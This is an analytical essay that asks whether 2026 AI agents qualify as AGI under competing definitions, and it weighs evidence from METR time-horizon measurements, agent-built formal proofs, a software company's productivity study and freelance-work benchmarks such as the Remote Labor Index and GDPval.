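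According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent AGI" matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across that range, an "expert AGI" matches the 90th, and the top level surpasses everyone. The comparison with skilled people matters because most adults know hardly any tax law, so a system could know more than 90% of them and still be a poor tax adviser. Todd notes that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random.

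*AGI Defined* reports that Morris and colleagues rated the large models of 2023 as "emerging AGI", a level below "competent". Todd adds that a 2025 update kept the same rating. Under this scheme, an agent can be rated expert at programming but only emerging overall, which is more informative than a yes or no. However, Fletcher and Khan point out that the scheme doesn't specify which tasks count or how to sample them. A tester who picks mostly programming tasks will give such an agent a higher rating than one who picks mostly sales calls.

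In March 2026, another DeepMind team proposed a way to choose the tasks. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

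Testers would give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that falling behind people in even one faculty would clearly show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. Kahn takes them to suggest that AGI requires at least the median score in all ten faculties, though the paper doesn't set an official threshold.

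Most people would miss that bar, because they are below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median in all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the share, but only to about one in eleven if scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. A system that fell slightly short in one faculty would therefore resemble most people, but one that could barely learn or remember would not.

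DeepMind has not published a profile of any real system. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, because good tests are lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The company announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to get outside researchers to build such tests.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. An agent's saved notes would then count as part of the agent. They accept the drawback that the same model seems more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests an agent's memory if the agent can search the web.

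### Learning new skills efficiently

Suppose two agents have to use a company's new booking software. One reads the manual and practises for ten minutes, while the other needs 100,000 practice runs. Both then complete 95% of bookings correctly. An employer who looks only at the final score would rate them equally, but the first is the better learner.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a definition on this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. In a very simplified form:

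efficiency = skill gained ÷ (prior knowledge + practice)

As Fletcher and Khan explain it, he objects to ordinary tests because developers can "buy" a high score with enough data or narrow training on the task. The score then shows that the system has a skill, but not that it could learn another. This matters for agents because real jobs keep changing. A shop assistant has to deal with a new till, a new manager and a product nobody has seen before, usually without thousands of examples to learn from.

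Chollet's definition is difficult to apply because a system's prior experience is very hard to measure. A language model has read so much text that its developers may not know whether it has seen something like the "new" task before. The definition also sets no threshold at which efficient learning becomes AGI, so it can be used to rank systems but not to decide which ones qualify. An efficient learner also isn't necessarily the most useful one. A clever ten-year-old may learn faster than any agent, but a company with a tax return due tomorrow needs somebody who already knows the rules. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning on unfamiliar problems, and agents' scores on them have risen quickly.

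### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Definitions that list several abilities also need a rule for combining them. Adding up points, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, amounts to taking the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then appear general while failing completely at something essential. The geometric mean is stricter because it multiplies the scores, so a very low one pulls down the whole result. The minimum is the strictest, since only the worst ability counts. For ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, each out of 100:

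- arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10
- geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)
- minimum = the lowest of the ten scores

Here are two invented agents, one with a jagged profile and one with the same moderate score in everything:

| Ability | Jagged agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 100 | 75 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 75 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 90 | 75 |
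| Working memory | 90 | 75 |
| Storing new memories | 10 | 75 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 80 | 75 |
| Visual processing | 80 | 75 |
| Auditory processing | 80 | 75 |
| Speed | 80 | 75 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **81** | **75** |
| **Geometric mean** | **71** | **75** |
| **Minimum** | **10** | **75** |

The jagged agent scores higher on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other two, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about which agent is closer to AGI.

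The averaging rule also affects which improvements count most. If the jagged agent's memory score rose from 10 to 20, its arithmetic mean would rise by one point and its geometric mean by about five. Raising its visual score from 80 to 90 would also add one point to the arithmetic mean, but less than one to the geometric mean. A laboratory could therefore raise the arithmetic mean by working on whatever was easiest to improve, but to raise the geometric mean it would do best to work on the agent's memory.

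A small change in a very low score can change the geometric mean a lot. The jagged agent would get about 57 with a memory score of 1, but 0 with a memory score of 0. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, using figures that include an earlier total of 58% for the model. The mean is above zero only because the calculation replaces GPT-5's memory score of zero with a tiny positive number. Fourati prefers a measure that averages the results over a range of rules from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 24%.

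How the ten scores are combined matters only if the bar is set below 100, because ten scores of 100 give 100 under every rule. Nine perfect scores and a 50 give an arithmetic mean of 95, and nine perfect scores and a zero give a mean of 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system of the second kind would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

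Neither extreme seems right for people. A blind person would score zero on much of the visual test, so taking the minimum score would class a blind person who runs a law firm as having no general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues allow for this to some extent, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A weakness matters less when something else can compensate for it, as screen readers do for many blind people, and more when the work needs several abilities at once. For example, an agent that writes well but forgets what a client decided last week will get the content of the client's letters wrong.

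Fourati's case for balance relies partly on human psychology, where mental abilities tend to go together and a severe deficit in one often limits others. This is weaker evidence about AI, because a language model can be strong in one ability and lack another. GPT-5's profile, for example, has a high score for mathematics and a zero for memory. A single score is therefore less informative about an AI than about a person, since a stranger who is good at mathematics can almost certainly remember a shopping list, but we can't assume the same of a new model.

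In companies' shorter definitions, the same choice comes down to a single word. Fletcher and Khan quote one from Google, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and one from Microsoft that describes AGI as matching people at "all tasks". A system that fails at some tasks could make up for it elsewhere under Google's definition but not under Microsoft's. Todd quotes a version from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that uses "nearly all", which allows only a few failures.

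### Does "human-level" mean anything?

Nearly all these definitions use people as the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ enormously in talent, education, culture and tools, and there is no standard list of tasks for comparing them. Even if everyone agreed on which people to use as the standard, human ability still wouldn't be general in any formal sense, because people are good at the tasks their environment has prepared them for. They immediately understand a hint in conversation but do badly at multiplying large numbers, which is trivial for a machine.

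Majumdar treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. Without these, Majumdar says, a claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

Whether an agent performs at a human worker's level can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent handles 95% of invoices correctly but succeeds in only 20% of telephone negotiations, while an office worker succeeds at 80% of both. If nine tasks in ten are invoices, the agent's overall success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, which is better than the worker's 80%. If nine in ten are negotiations, the agent's rate falls to 27.5%, while the worker's stays at 80%.

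But vague words can still have clear cases. In the example, an agent that succeeded at 95% of invoices and 90% of negotiations would beat the worker under every possible mix of the two, so nobody would need to agree on the mix. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not AGI on any sensible choice of people and tasks, and a system that outperformed specialists in every kind of mental work would be AGI on every such choice. Todd accepts that the exact line is arbitrary but thinks human level is a natural place for it, because a system that can do almost everything people can do would act less like a tool and more like an addition to the workforce.

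Majumdar also proves that a system can qualify under one mix of tasks and fail after an arbitrarily small change to that mix. This is a good reason to distrust a system that only just passes, but a weaker reason to distrust one that passes by a wide margin on many different mixes. The point that people aren't formally general also counts against the formal standard. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everybody accepts, so a definition that excludes them is far from what the term means. Majumdar's argument still supports the sensible demand that anyone who declares AGI should state the tasks, the people and the conditions, which Huang's September post did not do.

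### One agent, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones made this kind of comparison for the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performance at a chosen set of tasks. It did not support the claim under the definitions based on levels, psychological abilities and learning efficiency, and the economic definition gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the systems are now old, but the method is useful.

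The table below applies the definitions to an OpenClaw agent running on GPT-6 Astra, which combines the program Huang discussed in March with the model he praised in September. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged Astra to be AGI by its own criteria, but noted that what the model learns lasts for only one session. OpenClaw saves notes that remain available after a session ends.

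| Definition | What the agent would have to do | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, counting all paid work | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision | Very unlikely | Definition: physical work counts, and the agent has no body |
| OpenAI's Charter, counting only computer work | The same, for jobs done at a computer | Not shown | Facts: how well agents do many different jobs |
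| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% on all ten abilities | No, if saved notes don't count as memory; otherwise untested | Both: the rule about notes, and the missing scores |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent AGI" | Match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | At least "emerging"; "competent" is open | Both: which tasks to include, and how the agent does on them |
| Burnell and colleagues, on Kahn's reading | Reach the human median in all ten faculties | Untested | Facts: the full set of tests doesn't exist yet |
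| Chollet | Learn unfamiliar skills efficiently | No yes or no | Definition: it has no threshold |
| Google's short definition | Be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Plausibly yes | Definition: which tasks, which people and how to count "most" |
| Fridman | Start, grow and run a company worth more than $1 billion | Not shown | Facts: whether an agent has done it or could |

The case that AGI has arrived is strongest under Google's definition. The agent can write, program, translate, summarise, calculate and answer questions about almost any subject, so it could do most of the cognitive tasks on a list made up mainly of these. The result may differ if the list also includes managing a project for a year, calming an angry customer and learning a trade on the job. Both lists contain real cognitive tasks, so more testing of the agent won't show which list is right.

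The dispute over notes is also about the definition, because both sides can agree on how OpenClaw's notes work and still disagree about whether using them counts as remembering. By contrast, two people who accept the Charter's definition for computer work, and agree on how to count it, might disagree about whether the agent would outperform most accountants. They could settle that by giving the agent and some accountants the same books to balance.

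Some disagreements involve both different systems and different criteria. Early in 2026, Todd concluded that the agents of the time were not AGI under any of the most prominent definitions. In September, Forrester concluded that Astra was AGI. Astra was a newer model, so part of the difference may be real progress, but Forrester also used its own criteria. To find out how much the agents had improved, someone would have to apply Todd's definitions to Astra or Forrester's criteria to the earlier agents.

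## Can agents build software without a person directing them?

Agents probably come closest to replacing a skilled person in software work, which would also be the first step in creating Huang's imaginary app. But "agents can build software" can refer to four different achievements: passing a coding test, finishing a long task, delivering a working product, and producing something that people use. An agent may manage one without the next. For example, it could fix every bug in a test but handle a large program badly, or build a working website that nobody visits.

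### Passing a coding test

In a typical coding benchmark, the agent receives an existing program and a description of a bug or a missing feature. It edits the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The best models now solve most of these tasks, including about 80% of the public ones in SWE-Bench Pro.

Which model is best depends on the tests. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state of the art in software engineering. However, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 164 on Epoch AI's index of coding benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Both companies have since released newer versions. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that combining many benchmarks into Epoch AI's general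 index means giving up an easily understood unit. The same is true of the coding index, so an employer can't tell from a three-point lead how much more work Fable could do.

Maintainers may reject code that passes a benchmark's tests, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a project could accept 80% of the agent's work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review agents' solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, an older benchmark built from real bugs. The maintainers rejected about half of them, often because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. For example, an agent might fix a bug by adding a special case for it, which passes the test but makes the code harder for the next programmer to work with. The agents in that study were older than Astra, and newer ones may do better.

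### How METR measures long tasks

Most coding tests involve fairly short jobs. To test agents on longer ones, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR begins by timing people on its tasks. At the start of 2026, its suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typically, about four people with an average of five years' relevant experience attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give.

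The agent then gets six attempts at each task, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. As Nguyen and Fithian write it:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A more capable agent has a higher α, while β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero. This gives log₂(t) = α ÷ β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α ÷ β).

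GPT-5, from August 2025, makes a convenient example because both of its horizons are available. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and ln(4) is about 1.39. Going from 137 minutes to 25 means halving the length of the task about 2.45 times, so β is 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or about 0.57. Each halving then multiplies the odds of success by e^0.57, or roughly 1.76:

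| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 0.57 to 1 | 36% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 1.76 to 1 | 64% |
| 34 minutes | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| 25 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 17 minutes | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |

The chance of success rises slowly as tasks get shorter, so someone who wants more reliability has to accept much shorter tasks. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. That estimate isn't trustworthy, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks. Still, the estimate shows that a 50% horizon is much longer than the jobs an owner could hand over without checking the work.

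METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. It adds that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An agent also does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

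### A working week

METR published new figures on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the 2025 paper.

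This is faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave it only about a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours.

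If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the 80% horizon is much shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The ratio may be similar for Astra, because Nguyen and Fithian found that they could predict success better by assuming it falls equally steeply with task length for every model than by fitting a separate slope to each. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about seven hours, or one working day. It would still be remarkable for a program to do a skilled engineer's work on tasks that long, even though it would fail at one in five of them.

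The exact figure is uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of the November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By May, METR was already warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, because its suite had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more, and METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The November suite includes much longer tasks, which helps, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

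Human times were a weak point even before that. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the error may favour the agents or count against them. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon in hours.

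A more serious concern is that METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. METR compares them to work that a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and says an experienced employee might be much quicker. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

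*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the difference is enormous, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research work. A projection of METR's chart put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

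Part of this gap comes from the projection, which Naam took from a general index of AI ability rather than from METR's own measurements. When he compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also discusses the objection that staff at an AI laboratory may give agents problems that no person could solve. Such problems would have to be very common to explain the gap, because even seven hours, the rough estimate for Astra above, is about 35 times as long as 12 minutes. Agents seem to be very good at long, well-specified jobs, but much less dependable on the jobs that come up during a workday.

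Current agents may lack the judgment to build software without a person directing them. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Although neither task is programming, both resemble the earlier step of deciding what software is worth building.

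### Projects finished by teams of agents

Some of the longest jobs that agents have completed are computer-checked proofs, which are a kind of software. The writer puts every definition and step of an argument into a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. A sentence such as "the other case is similar", which a human reader would accept, may take pages to write out formally.

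In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A month later the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff completed the computer-checked version in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

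In both projects, people chose the theorems and directed the agents, which worked from proofs by earlier mathematicians. But one researcher can't read everything that dozens of agents write in 11 days, so most of the detailed work must have gone ahead without review. The result was still a finished product that does what it is supposed to do. This is evidence against the view that agents can only produce short snippets of code for a programmer to assemble.

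The proof checker made this possible. It determines exactly whether each step is valid, using very little computation, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed into the others' work. People only need to check that the formal statement at the top is the theorem they meant. A program for booking holidays has no such checker. Tests can confirm that the payment button works, but not that the page is easy to understand or that customers will trust it with their card details.

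A long proof is also easy to divide among agents. Once they know exactly what each smaller result must state, different agents can prove the results at the same time. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they can be divided in the same way. The parts of a 15,000-page proof are far more connected, since they have to fit together and a badly chosen definition can cause trouble much later. Still, the agents' 24 days of work don't show that they have a time horizon as long as the years a person would have needed for the same work.

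### What happened at one company

Companies usually give agents to programmers rather than leaving them to work alone on a project for 11 days. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

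The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company had labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

People could meet a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests for new features rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

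AI may not have caused all of the doubling, because developers chose when to start using it, and keen adopters may differ from the rest. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to developers whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice, which is plausible because the gain did grow the longer people used the tools. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on how much its developers could spend on it. It is safer to conclude that AI raised output considerably than that AI doubled it.

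The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so quality did not visibly collapse. The number of these reversals per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem, and code that is slow, insecure or hard to maintain can stay in a product for years.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to about 21%, and many of the rest were approved without one. Something similar may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review tended to decline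 as signs of automation increased. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30% of those from contributors whom the paper classes as operators of fleets of agents. However, the gap between AI and other code disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a small number of very active people may account for most of it.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, agents wrote most of the code, and in a growing share of cases no person examined it before it went into the product. But developers still decided what to ask for, so the study is evidence about people working with agents. It also doesn't measure how often developers had to correct an agent or start again. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The older code also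 used different technology, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that an old program depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which a long-serving engineer remembers but an agent can't look up.

Huang has also applied his distinction between a job and its tasks to programming. At the All-In Summit in September, he said that the forecast of AI writing 90% of code within six to twelve months had "turned out to be wrong", according to Sina's *黄仁勋：90%代码由AI生成并没有发生* (2026). He called writing code "typing", and said that engineering existed before typing and that there would be plenty of it afterward. In the same interview he repeated that AGI had arrived, by which he meant AI as smart as an ordinary person. The 90% figure is an awkward example for him because AI did reach it at the company that He and colleagues studied, but that company still needed its engineers,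 as his distinction would suggest.

### Software that people use

More code is valuable only if it ends up in software people want. MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) summarizes a study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of how successive generations of AI coding tools affected each stage of software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

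It makes sense that the gain shrinks at each stage, because coding is only part of the work of releasing a program. A team also has to agree on what the program should do, test it, fix what the tests reveal and prepare to support its users. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other steps soon limit the pace. In an invented example, a small team spends four weeks coding a new version and six weeks on everything else. If AI makes the coding nearly three times as fast (a rise of 180%), the four weeks become about a week and a half. The whole version then takes about seven and a half weeks instead of ten, and the team can release about 35% more versions a year. That is close to the 30% increase that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. Better agents could shorten the other steps as well, so the increase could grow beyond 30%.

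Downloads are different because they depend on other people. An agent can write a second virtual-pet app as easily as the first, but doing so doesn't increase the number of people who want one. If 30% more programs compete for the same number of downloads, the average program gets 23% fewer (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3).

A large increase in software has not brought a large increase in use. This suggests that building an app is not the main obstacle to reaching customers, which weakens the example Huang used in March to defend his claim. In that example, an agent creates a viral app that reaches a few billion customers.

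These results are averages, so they don't rule out a single enormous success like Huang's example. With more apps available, one might meet a demand nobody had noticed. But if people have limited time and money for new apps, extra releases mostly lower each one's chances. Evidence for Huang's view would have to show agents choosing what to build and finding customers for it more successfully than the average developer, which the amount of code they write doesn't measure.

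## Can agents find paid work and do it to a client's standard?

Freelance work should be an easier way for an agent to make money than selling an app, because a freelancer can start earning with one client, while an app needs a great many customers to make real money. Huang told Fridman in March that people in China were already getting agents to look for jobs, do work and make money. These are three separate claims, since an agent might send hundreds of applications without getting a reply, do good work on a job that its owner found, or bring in less in fees than it costs to run.

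Suppose a student in Shanghai connects OpenClaw to her account on a freelance site. She picks a translation job, the agent translates the text, she corrects it, and the client pays her $40. She could truthfully say that her agent made $40. Another student leaves his agent running overnight. It searches the listings, writes 200 proposals, wins one job and delivers the work without his help. He also receives $40, but the model calls cost him $60, so he loses money even though his agent did far more by itself.

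To tell such cases apart, we need to know who found the work, who did it, whose account the client paid, and what was left after costs. Huang gave none of these details in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview and didn't name a single agent or client, so his remark is only an anecdote. It is believable, because an agent that can use a browser can fill in an application form. But there is much better evidence on whether agents can do the work once someone gives it to them.

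### Real freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on paid projects that freelancers had already completed. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected the projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for individual jobs. The team started with 550 and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received, the finished work, and the time and cost the freelancer reported.

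The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound effects, data analysis and web apps. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but a few large ones raise the averages to $632.60 and 28.9 hours. The team excluded work that involves physical labour or direct contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge.

Three trained evaluators compare the agent's files for each project with the professional's. Each judges whether the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

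Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agree on close calls, because the early agents failed almost every project. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Close calls have probably become more common as agents have improved.

The standard is also stricter than some clients would apply. A café owner who paid a designer $200 for a logo might have been happy with a slightly worse one for $5, but the worse logo would fail the test. On the other hand, nobody in the test hires an agent or pays it. Scale Labs publishes a figure called "dollars earned", but this is the sum of what the human freelancers charged for the projects the agent passed.

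| Agent | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), some reports that month gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the November figures, which come from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others.

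The best score has doubled about four times in a little over a year, so the earlier pass rate of 2.5% of projects is badly out of date as evidence that agents can't do freelance work. Hinchcliffe warns against extending the trend, and it can't continue for long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

Better models explain only part of the improvement. The spending limit for each project rose from $30 at launch to $50 by July, or $150 for Fable 5. By then, each agent also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. According to the Center for AI Safety, this review improved the results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. A client who wants a finished animation won't care which part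 of the system got better, but the scores exaggerate how quickly the models themselves improved between October and July.

### Where the work falls short

Even Fable 5.2 fails on most of the projects. When the index launched, Scale Labs found poor quality in about 46% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished work in about 36%, such as videos that stopped too early. About 18% had corrupt, empty or wrong files. In roughly 15%, the files didn't match each other, such as views of a house that showed different designs. Some projects failed for more than one reason. The successes were mostly in audio work, logos and advertisements, written reports and looking up data.

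In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than anything earlier agents had produced, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety also shows Fable 5's animated advertisement and its floor plans with a redesigned bathroom, and considers none of the three good enough for a client to accept. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen, as anyone opening the file would have seen immediately.

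Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. In software, by contrast, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR's time horizons depend on that pattern. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. An agent with a time horizon of a week in software may therefore be unable to do an afternoon's work in another field.

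At 41%, the agent falls well short of a professional in each field, and people who use that standard can count the remaining 59% against Huang's claim. But no single professional produced the human work in the index. An experienced animator would probably fail most of the architecture and audio projects, and a typical office worker might not pass any of the 240. A system that matches specialists on 41% of such varied work probably has a wider range than any individual freelancer, so people who compare AI with a typical adult can reasonably count the result as evidence for the claim.

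### Why GDPval looks so different

Agents looked much closer to professionals in another test from the same autumn. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching industry experts in work quality. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

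The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks, and GPT-5 did so on about two in five. Yet GPT-5 passed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Its two scores are so far apart that the tests must be measuring different things.

The type of work probably accounts for most of the gap. GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models are good at producing. The Remote Labor Index has many more videos, 3D models and technical drawings, and an agent has to operate specialised software to make them and check how they look. Many of its projects also require several files that fit together. An agent can write a good description of a house and draw a good front view, and still fail if the windows are in different places on the floor plan.

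Task length is a less convincing explanation. GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, roughly a quarter of the average for Remote Labor Index projects, but agents did no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones. The grading standard may matter more. A GDPval grader can prefer one of two reports when neither is quite ready to send, while an evaluator for the index has to decide whether a client would accept the work.

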